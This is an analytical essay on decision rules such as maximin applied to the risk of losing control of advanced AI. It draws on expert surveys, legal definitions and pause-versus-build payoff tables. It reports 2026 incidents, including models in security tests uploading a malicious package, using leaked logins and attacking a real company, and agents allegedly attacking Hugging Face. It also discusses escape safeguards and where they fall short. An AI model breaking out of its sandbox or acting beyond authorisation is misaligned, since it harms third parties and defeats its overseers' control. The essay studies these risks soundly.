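One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections to Peterson's argument is that many writers want a precautionary principle mainly for cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer. Peterson's conditions compare known outcomes, so his result doesn't cover such cases. But this isn't a defense of maximin or disaster avoidance, since neither can compare outcomes that nobody has thought of.

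Another objection is that the trade-off condition assumes what many advocates of precaution deny. Peterson himself describes them as holding that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even when the potential benefit is enormous. If that is their view, it naturally conflicts with a condition that lets benefits compensate for a greater chance of catastrophe. This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, because a person can refuse all such trade-offs without contradicting herself. But she then has to accept the strict reading of "unacceptable", which requires a de minimis threshold.

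Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose the chances at the power plant are as follows.

| | Neither repair is fatal | Y is fatal | X is fatal in one of five ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 40% | 20% | 8% for each way, 40% in total |

X has a 40% chance of killing the team, twice that of Y. But Peterson's rule compares Y's 20% chance with the 8% chance of just one of the five ways X could kill them, so it favours X. If the service groups those five ways together, the rule favours Y. As with the dam, the result depends on how finely someone divides the danger.

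This refutes the rule as Peterson worded it, but the obvious repair is again to use each option's total chance of a fatal outcome. The repair doesn't remove the conflict in the earlier table of gains and losses, because each option there has only one fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule would be coherent if it took into account the likelihood and badness of all the fatal outcomes. Such a rule would have to let large gains compensate for extra danger or reject the trade-off condition.

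Stewart extends Peterson's results to cases where the chooser can't rank every pair of outcomes by value or every pair of events by likelihood. Under deep uncertainty, the chooser counts one event as at least as likely as another only if it is at least as likely under every probability distribution she considers. If her evidence doesn't rule out any distribution, she can make this comparison only where logic guarantees it, as with the frozen lake.

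Peterson suggested that if two options are incomparable and an agent may choose one, she may also choose the other. Stewart shows why this is doubtful. Suppose one reasonable way of weighing her values ranks X above Y and Y above Z, while another reverses that order. X and Y are then incomparable. She may choose X or Z, each of which is best on one ranking. Y is best on neither, but Peterson's suggestion would still allow her to choose it.

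Stewart's own proofs don't rely on such a rule about incomparable options. They concern only which options a person may choose, and they drop Peterson's third and fourth conditions. This also answers an objection from Steel, who doubted that anyone could say how much less likely catastrophe must become to exactly offset a smaller chance of a very good outcome. The proofs don't need an exact balance, because a single permitted exception to the precautionary rule is enough for a contradiction. But the rule forbids an option only when the chooser can say it is sufficiently more likely to be fatal. If she can't compare the likelihoods, there is no contradiction, but the rule doesn't help her choose.

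### How much more dangerous must an option be?

Kavka can avoid the contradiction because his principle applies only when the differences between non-disastrous outcomes are small. Suppose a safer option yields 0 if all goes well and a riskier one yields g. Both yield −L in a disaster, which has probability p under the safer option and q under the riskier one. The safer option has the higher expected utility when:

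(q − p)L > (1 − q)g

If the safer option can't end in disaster, p is 0 and the formula gives the break-even probability from the earlier section, g/(g + L). If p is 1% and L is 1,000, the results are:

| Extra gain from the riskier option (g) | Chance of disaster above which the riskier option is worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | About 1.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |

If the riskier option offers no extra gain, the chooser only needs to know which option is more dangerous. If the gain is 1, she also has to judge that the riskier option's chance of disaster is higher by about a tenth of a percentage point. She may be able to do this without knowing either chance, but it is a stronger judgment than a ranking. If the gain is 100, the riskier option can be almost ten times as likely to end in disaster and still have the higher expected utility. A precautionary rule that always forbids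 the more dangerous option conflicts with such trade-offs. Kavka's principle does not, because its conditions exclude gains that large relative to the disaster.

A chooser who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe when she cannot eliminate it must therefore at least compare likelihoods, unless the comparison follows from logic. In the version of the power plant example where X puts ten people at risk and Y puts eleven, a security service that wants to minimise expected deaths should choose Y if X is more than 1.1 times as likely as Y to kill the team. The service believes X is about twice as likely to do so, which is enough reason to choose Y even if it has no idea how likely either repair is to go wrong.

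## Can AI catastrophe be called realistic without giving its probability?

Gardiner's realism condition is especially hard to apply to advanced AI, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and also about whether anyone can estimate its probability. To compare the accounts of "realistic", it helps to hold one scenario fixed. People lose control of an advanced AI system, or of many such systems, and cannot regain it. The systems' actions then kill a large part of humanity. (People could also kill on that scale by using AI to make weapons, but that is a different scenario with different evidence.)

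### What do experts estimate?

On the simplest account, an outcome is realistic if its probability is above some cut-off. Researchers have asked experts for the probability of AI catastrophe several times. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% for the specialists and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

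Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome. Although the groups contained different people, the result suggests that the answers depend partly on how vividly a question describes the danger.

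Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, suggests one reason for the spread. The experts fell into two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. All these surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, so opinions may have changed since.

Taken at face value, the figures seem to satisfy both the realism condition and the knowledge condition. The lowest median, 0.38%, is 3,800 times a cut-off of one in a million, so the scenario counts as realistic. The estimates also differ enough to affect a decision. If the break-even probability were 1%, the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction would favour caution and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not, so a chooser who did not know which to trust might turn to maximin. If it were 0.1%, both estimates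 would favour caution, and she would not need maximin.

But the spread of expert opinion is not the same as the range of probabilities that the evidence permits. A median also hides answers close to zero or one. And people who must answer in percentages are unlikely to write 0.00001%, even if they think the scenario absurd, so surveys like these may not show how low reasonable estimates can go.

Some experts give only a lower limit for the probability. Conn (2017) interviewed six researchers and philosophers for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, and one of them, the computer scientist Bart Selman, said of the risk, "I'm quite certain it's not zero". This again puts the cut-off at zero, which is too weak for a realism condition because falling satellites and dictatorships caused by climate treaties also have a probability above zero.

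### Can unreliable estimates clear a cut-off?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on figures like these. Forecasters can't estimate the probability by counting how often similar events have happened, because no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. They can't calculate it from a well-tested theory either, because nobody has one. They have to use their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can check how good that judgment is for rare or unprecedented events.

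The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, illustrates the last point. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event does not occur, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04, a difference of 0.05. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in 10,000 scores almost exactly 0. These scores differ by only about 0.0001, although one forecaster thought the event a hundred times as likely as the other did. A forecaster can therefore have an outstanding record on ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about remote dangers.

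If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the knowledge condition holds, which helps a defender of maximin. But their argument also undermines the probability account of realism, because she can't reject the estimates as worthless for calculating expected utility and then rely on them to show that the scenario's probability is above the cut-off.

She could try to defend the weaker claim that the estimates are too imprecise for calculation but good enough to set a lower limit on the probability. An inaccurate scale might still show that a suitcase weighs more than a feather. For AI, she would need a reason to think that the experts' estimates are not off by a factor of several thousand, and their agreement is not enough if nobody has tested any of them on such questions.

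McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds the same difficulty in the debate about whether AI systems can suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends precautions when the chance that a system is sentient would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that any such rule needs a probability threshold, and that our estimates have such large margins of error that we often can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on. The threshold for catastrophe may be much lower, so more of the margin would lie above it. But if the margin extends to zero, even a very low threshold falls within it, and we still can't tell whether the risk exceeds the threshold.

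In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient and that people with very different views of the risk can support. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are useful even if no AI system ever escapes human control. The advice is sensible for measures that everyone has reason to want, and following it doesn't require deciding whether the catastrophe is realistic. But it leaves open whether to adopt measures that would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were realistic, such as a long pause in development.

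### A bar that falls as the stakes rise

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics often demand too much evidence before they take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He is criticizing an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. He argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would do so much harm that those who want to set it aside must make an exceptionally strong case. He does not claim that such a catastrophe is likely.

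This is explicitly a sliding cut-off for likelihood, and Price suggests a figure. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, so if about three flights a year have serious accidents, the rate is about one in 12 million, which he rounds to one in ten million. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

All the survey medians are far above that limit. Suppose a sceptic thinks the scenario is impossible, but accepts that it would have a 1% chance if she were wrong. For the overall chance to be below one in ten million, she must be more than 99.999% sure she is right. Price is right to ask whether people who dismiss the danger have considered the chance that they are mistaken.

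The comparison with flying is very rough, though. A crash might kill 200 people, whereas a catastrophe that killed all eight billion of us would be 40 million times as deadly. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same would lower the limit from one in ten million to one in 400 trillion. It is hard to think of a story that anyone could confidently say falls below that limit. Price also wants us to listen to people with relevant expertise, which excludes many invented dangers that the low limit would let in. But then separating realistic dangers from fantasies depends partly on expertise, and not only on the limit.

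Price's own historical example also depends on expertise. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. Price reports that NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The danger was realistic on either figure, and the engineers' knowledge of the seals was a good reason to delay the launch whether or not anyone could settle the number. Price acknowledges that AI researchers disagree much more than those engineers did.

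Price's rule also requires only that people take a danger seriously, which could mean studying it or buying some protection. Maximin gives a listed danger far more influence, so someone who accepts Price's threshold for taking a danger seriously can still reject it as the test for which dangers to list.

### Does concern about catastrophe presuppose that it is likely?

In 2017 AI researchers and others drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One of them requires that planning and mitigation for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be "commensurate with their expected impact". The computer scientist Dan Weld endorsed it but told Conn that it made him uneasy because he detected "an implicit premise" that AI has "a significant probability of posing an existential risk".

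The principle, read literally, has no such premise. "Expected impact" normally means impact weighted by probability, so if the probability is tiny, the principle may require very little. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had almost the opposite complaint. He pointed out that the principle does not include the claim that the usual methods of building very capable AI would carry an appreciable existential risk, and he wanted a version with "more teeth".

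Weld still had a point about emphasis. An organisation that puts a danger on a short list of principles suggests that the danger deserves attention, just as a hotel's shark notice suggests that swimmers should expect sharks. Under maximin, listing an AI catastrophe would do more than emphasise it, because whoever lists it has already made the decision that Weld wanted to question.

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to the word "commensurate". A response could be proportional to a danger's probability, its severity, or the product of the two, and Lin feared that using the product would mislead us when a catastrophe is extremely improbable. His example was a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, which comes to 80 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. That is serious, but governments regularly deal with comparable numbers. The calculation becomes unmanageable only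 if we also count a vast number of future people or treat extinction as infinitely bad. Lin's probability is also a tenth of Price's upper limit, so they could agree that a danger this remote might not need a drastic response.

### Which steps have evidence?

An alternative is to judge whether a scenario is realistic by its causes, which means dividing it into steps and looking for evidence of each. Incidents in 2026 provided a good deal of evidence for the early steps.

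In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

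Anthropic first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After investigating further, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

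Events at OpenAI were larger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acted together to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

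The table compares the steps of the scenario with this evidence.

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| AI systems act beyond what people authorised | Strong: it happened at both companies |
| They reach outside systems | Strong, although configuration mistakes or weak barriers helped |
| People fail to notice in time to prevent harm | Strong for periods of days or longer |
| People try to regain control and cannot | None: people ended or contained the incidents |
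| The systems gain the means to kill on a vast scale | None directly |
| They use those means, on purpose or as a side effect | None |

Anthropic's assessment also contains some evidence against the later steps. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide from human oversight. One of its research models stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode from various points. A system without hidden goals could still cause great harm by recklessly pursuing its assigned task. But a system that people can't stop would presumably have to resist or evade them, and the Claude models did neither.

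Developers have also made it harder for an escape to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and looks for weaknesses by having teams of models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

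OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The incident supports both sides, because the model got out despite the improvements made after July, but this time the company's own monitors caught it. The 35-second control would also be much less useful against a model that had copied itself to computers outside the company, and none of the incidents described above tested that.

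The step about means of killing depends partly on ability. OpenAI rates its latest models "High" for biological and chemical capability, a rating that concerns how much a model could help people make biological and chemical weapons. So a system may have the necessary knowledge before it has any way, or any tendency, to use it without human help.

### What can the early steps tell us about the rest?

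Evidence for an early step should raise our estimate of the whole chain, but how much depends on how likely we thought that step was. If someone thought there was an even chance that AI systems would ever break out in this way, learning that they have should double her estimate of the probability of catastrophe, other things being equal. If she thought the chance was one in a hundred, her estimate should rise a hundredfold, and if she had always expected such incidents, it should hardly change.

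Even if the first three steps were certain, the overall probability could still vary widely. Suppose each of the last three steps has the same probability, given that the previous one has happened.

| Chance of each remaining step | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

With a cut-off of one in a million, the scenario is realistic if and only if each remaining step has a chance of at least one in 100. The early incidents don't determine which row is right.

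The number of incidents also doesn't give us a probability. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did) and found nothing of similar severity beyond the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic built an artificial version of the test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. So this kind of behaviour is extremely rare or very common depending on which cases we count. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that we lack comparable past events applies even to the early steps, and much more strongly to mass death, for which we have no cases.

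### Does a causal chain need a probability?

Whether the scenario passes a test based on causes depends on which test we use. It does well on Resnik's criteria for plausibility, since there are scientific arguments for it and it has some similarity to past events. It is also consistent with basic scientific knowledge, as Katzav's test requires. But it is not a real possibility in Betz's demanding sense, because we are nowhere near knowing everything we could about it.

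Shue's test requires that scientists understand the mechanism and can see that the conditions for it are building up. More capable models, working for long periods with access to outside systems, are arguably such conditions. The mechanism is less clear. Glaciologists can explain how warm water melts an ice sheet from below, but no one has an equally well-tested explanation of how an escaped AI system would defeat every human attempt to stop it.

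A defender of the causal approach could argue that we can call an AI catastrophe realistic without giving its probability. She might accept a causal chain as realistic if some of its steps have happened and nothing we know rules out the rest. She could apply that test without any opinion about how likely the remaining steps are.

But Manson's story about emissions cuts would also pass this test. Expensive climate policies can raise prices and put some people out of work, so there is evidence for the first step, and nothing we know strictly rules out the depression, chaos and dictatorship that follow. Most people would say the story becomes less and less believable as it goes on. That judgment is about the missing steps, and it is hard to express except by saying that each is unlikely to follow from the one before.

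Requiring evidence for every step would exclude Manson's dictatorship, but it would also make the test useless for AI. If nobody could recover from the final steps, the first direct evidence that they can happen would come too late. A useful test must therefore accept indirect evidence, such as laboratory experiments, similar events in other fields, or models that come closer to resisting control each year. Someone then has to decide how much of it is enough.

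She can do that without naming a figure. She might say that an AI system resisting shutdown would be a fairly small change from behaviour we have already seen, whereas a rise in energy prices ending American democracy would be an enormous change. This compares the two chains without estimating the probability of either, but it is still a likelihood judgment, because its point is that one chain is more likely to be completed than the other.

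### What do laws and company rules require?

Lawmakers and companies have had to choose words for the same distinction. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), commonly called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the risk must be that a developer's work on a model "will materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to large property losses. The harm must come from a single incident of one of several kinds, including a model evading its developer's or user's control.

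"Contribute" requires a causal connection, and "foreseeable" requires that someone could anticipate the harm, but neither requires a numerical probability. "Material" is harder to interpret, since a risk may be material because the harm would be large or because it is likely enough to matter. The definition already covers the size of the harm by mentioning 50 people, so "material" presumably adds some requirement about likelihood. If so, the law sets a minimum likelihood without specifying it.

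The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53, but it uses the same word, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The Attorney General argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. This is a strong argument about a cyberattack, but it doesn't show that the deaths of billions are foreseeable, because far more would have to happen first. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but "meaningful" is another threshold without a number.

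An early version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to asking for a probability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the Californian law, said in October 2025 that the New York bill, unlike the Californian law, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. "Probable" refers to likelihood, and its ordinary meaning of "more likely than not" would exclude nearly every catastrophe discussed here. But the phrase in the bill covered harm that another person inflicts using a developer's model. The bill's test for whether a developer could release a model at all was whether doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a standard that depends on likelihood but specifies no level. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to the Californian law.

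OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) relies more on causes. OpenAI uses it to decide which dangerous capabilities to track. One criterion is that the risk be "plausible", meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. The others require the harm to be severe, measurable by tests, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to undo. None of these criteria requires a probability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of "catastrophic risk" from the Californian law, so OpenAI uses the law's standard of foreseeability as well as its own standard of plausibility.

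OpenAI sets its thresholds by what a model can do. Its *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold does not measure how often the model would use this ability to cause harm.

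Developers have good reason to ask first whether a model has the abilities a catastrophe requires. A model without them can't cause one, however badly it behaves, and developers can test abilities much more easily than they can forecast catastrophes. McClelland takes a similar approach to AI consciousness. Since nobody can settle whether a system is conscious, he suggests asking whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were. If it has none, it can't suffer, and nobody needs to estimate the chance that it is conscious.

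The approach is less helpful once a model has the abilities. The Preparedness Framework then requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. To judge whether they do, OpenAI has to consider how likely the safeguards are to fail and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but any replacement that permits the use of dangerous models will need a similar standard.

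OpenAI has since proposed putting more of the burden of proof on developers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any further large training run of a certain kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Nobody would then have to prove in advance that a catastrophe is realistic, because the developer would have to argue that training is safe enough to continue. But a developer can show only that an escape is improbable enough to accept, not that it is impossible, and OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

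## Are the gains from AI small enough, and the alternatives safe enough, for maximin?

Someone who accepts that losing control of AI is a realistic danger may still doubt that maximin is the right response. The small-gains condition requires the chooser to care little about what caution gives up, and the unacceptability condition assumes that caution avoids the intolerable outcomes. Both conditions are disputed for AI because a pause in development would delay new medicines and other benefits, and might leave humanity exposed to disasters that AI could have prevented.

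### Building now or pausing

The table below compares building more powerful AI now with pausing. The numbers are invented, and 0 means the world carries on much as it is.

| | AI proves uncontrollable | AI proves controllable | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the pause. The earlier formula gives a break-even probability of 1/11, so the pause also has the higher expected utility if the chance that AI is uncontrollable is more than about 9%.

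The unacceptability condition holds in this table, but the small-gains condition is doubtful because a gain a tenth as large as the loss is hardly "very little".

### A catastrophe that AI would have prevented

Stewart mentions slowing AI research as a choice in which nobody knows whether caution will help prevent extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) that the world without advanced AI is not safe either. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could help avoid wars and counter new biological weapons if it shared our goals. We can represent this possibility by adding a state in which AI is controllable and would prevent a catastrophe that otherwise happens.

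| | AI proves uncontrollable | AI proves controllable | AI would prevent another catastrophe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −1,000 | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin now ranks the options equally. It would select the pause if the global war were slightly less bad, at −999, and building if the war were slightly worse, at −1,001. Nobody can compare a global war with an AI catastrophe that precisely.

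Adding the third state also changes what other rules recommend. Comparing the next-worst outcomes favours building, since 100 is better than 0. Minimax regret favours pausing in the original table, where the largest regret is 100 for pausing and 1,000 for building. With the third state, the largest regret for pausing rises to 1,100, so the rule favours building. Gardiner's principle gives no recommendation, because the guaranteed minimum is now a catastrophe.

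So whoever decides whether to list the third state determines what maximin recommends. Expected utility is much less sensitive to that decision. Without the third state, the two options are equally good when the chance of uncontrollable AI is 9.1%. That threshold rises to 10% if the third state has a probability of 1%, and to about 18% if it has a probability of 10%.

It is hard to justify including the first state but not the third. Wars and epidemics have killed millions, so there is plenty of evidence for that kind of danger. But AI's ability to prevent such a catastrophe when nothing else could is as untested as the final steps of an AI takeover. Someone who favours a pause may think the third state much less likely than the first, and may be right. Maximin can't use that comparison of likelihoods, although Kavka's disaster avoidance principle can.

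Harsanyi had to stipulate that his traveller ran no other risk of dying soon. Anyone who uses maximin to defend a pause in AI development has to make a similar assumption, that humanity runs no other risk of extinction soon.

### Could the pause itself go wrong?

The zeros in the pause row are also questionable. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and then use it to rule without limits. Bostrom calls such outcomes quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them, and he grants that calls for a pause might also bring more money for safety research. His list shows that the worst outcome of a pause could be uncontrolled AI, built later or by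 someone else, though it doesn't show that pausing is more dangerous than building.

A pause may also be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer who must keep the danger below a fixed ceiling and finish any pause before its lead runs out. In one example, researchers would need 35.5 months to make it safe to resume, even if the pause began immediately, but the lead allows only 12, so no pause of the kind modelled meets both requirements. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a pause by one company and a pause enforced by every major country are different options with different worst cases.

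### Building with safeguards

Most proposals fall somewhere between building as fast as possible and stopping. Suppose developers can add safeguards, such as tests before release and a reliable way to shut a system down, but these reduce the gain from 100 to 80. If the AI is uncontrollable by ordinary means, the safeguards may hold, which returns everyone to 0, or they may fail. If we leave out the other catastrophe for the moment, the choice looks like this.

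| | Uncontrollable, but safeguards would hold | Uncontrollable, and safeguards would fail | Controllable | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Build with safeguards | 0 | −1,000 | 80 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin still selects the pause. It also ranks the two ways of building equally, however good the safeguards are. Comparing next-worst outcomes would favour building with safeguards, but the comparison would not reflect how often they fail. The expected utility of building with safeguards depends heavily on their reliability.

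| Chance that the safeguards fail when needed | Chance of uncontrollable AI below which building with safeguards beats pausing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 89% |

Under maximin, building with safeguards is as safe as pausing only if we don't count the safeguards' failure as realistic. The worst outcome is then 0 for both, and the possible gain of 80 breaks the tie in favour of building. If we also count the other catastrophe as realistic, maximin favours building with safeguards without needing a tie-break. The third option therefore adds another dispute about what is realistic, which engineers would normally settle by asking how likely the safeguards are to fail.

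Bostrom favours a middle course, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system. In one of his models, they test it repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% chance of causing one passes each test 80% of the time. A pass is good evidence that a system isn't among the very worst, but a dangerous system can still pass. Under maximin, the result would carry no weight, because the worst outcome of deploying a system that has passed is still a catastrophe.

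### Do benefits above survival matter much?

One reason to call the gains small is that people who already have good lives may care far more about keeping them than about improving them. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a future in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, without war or needless suffering. Intuitively, no better future seems good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

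But a pause doesn't guarantee anything like that future. At best it preserves today's world, in which, according to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day. A healthy person in a rich country may find that minimum satisfactory, but someone with an incurable disease probably won't.

MacAskill and Assadi use their example while arguing against a view they call Dichotomy, on which the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or extremely good. If Dichotomy were true, whether humanity survives and flourishes would matter much more than which flourishing future it reaches. They reject it because a permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, from wonderful to terrible, and because different groups might divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly, so that the total value could fall anywhere in between. They also argue that anyone unsure whether futures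 cluster at two extremes should give some weight to those in the middle.

Their main illustration is a choice about world government. Without one, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will cause human extinction with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk but make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 100, the government guarantees 95, while doing without it has an expected value of 99. Maximin selects the government, because 95 is better than extinction. Expected value favours the government only if the risk of extinction is above 5%, so here the 5% loss outweighs the 1% risk.

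This is a good objection to treating survival as all that matters, but it doesn't favour building AI quickly. MacAskill and Assadi list delaying advanced AI as one way to improve the long-term future, because it would give people more time to deliberate. If surviving futures differ greatly in value, the 100 under "AI proves controllable" could stand for anything from general flourishing to a dictator with an obedient AI. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they judge that this century is at least as likely to permanently fix some values, institutions or distributions of power as it is to bring human extinction. Their practical advice therefore depends partly on comparing likelihoods.

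They also argue that there is no limit to how bad the future could be, because for any future we imagine, we can imagine another with ten times as many people suffering. This makes it even harder to choose the worst case, which might be a lasting tyranny rather than extinction. An opponent of building AI can describe a tyranny that AI enforces, and an opponent of pausing can describe one that grew out of enforcing the pause.

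### How much would people alive today gain?

Bostrom makes the strongest case that the gains are large, though he deliberately considers only people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing well enough to give them 1,400 years instead. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This threshold comes from the break-even formula, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be one third, still well above the 9% in the invented table.

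Not everyone values a thousandth year as much as a fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this with a figure from health economics, but applying it to the simple calculation lowers the threshold only to about 93%. A more radical view, which he calls the "full cup", is that living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. This is in effect the small-gains condition applied to lifespan. Bostrom suspects that this view seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value time highly, but not that they would accept a large risk of immediate death to get more of it.

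The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, whereas most advocates of a pause want to build it later or leave that open. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, and the pause would make AI completely safe, then counting only deaths, the pause is worthwhile when building now has more than about a 4% chance of killing all eight billion of us. Hardly anyone would call 310 million deaths a small loss, but they are only about 4% of the deaths an extinction would cause. Whether the small-gains condition holds therefore depends on whether "small" means small in itself or small compared with the catastrophe. Rawls's wording suggests the first meaning, but the break-even probability depends on how large the gains are compared with the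 catastrophe.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait when each year of research makes AI safer, which requires a probability at every step. In his simplest model, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best time to launch is after about two and a half years, when the risk is about 3.4%. If it falls by only 1% of its current level each year, he recommends launching immediately, because people would die of other causes faster than the danger shrank.

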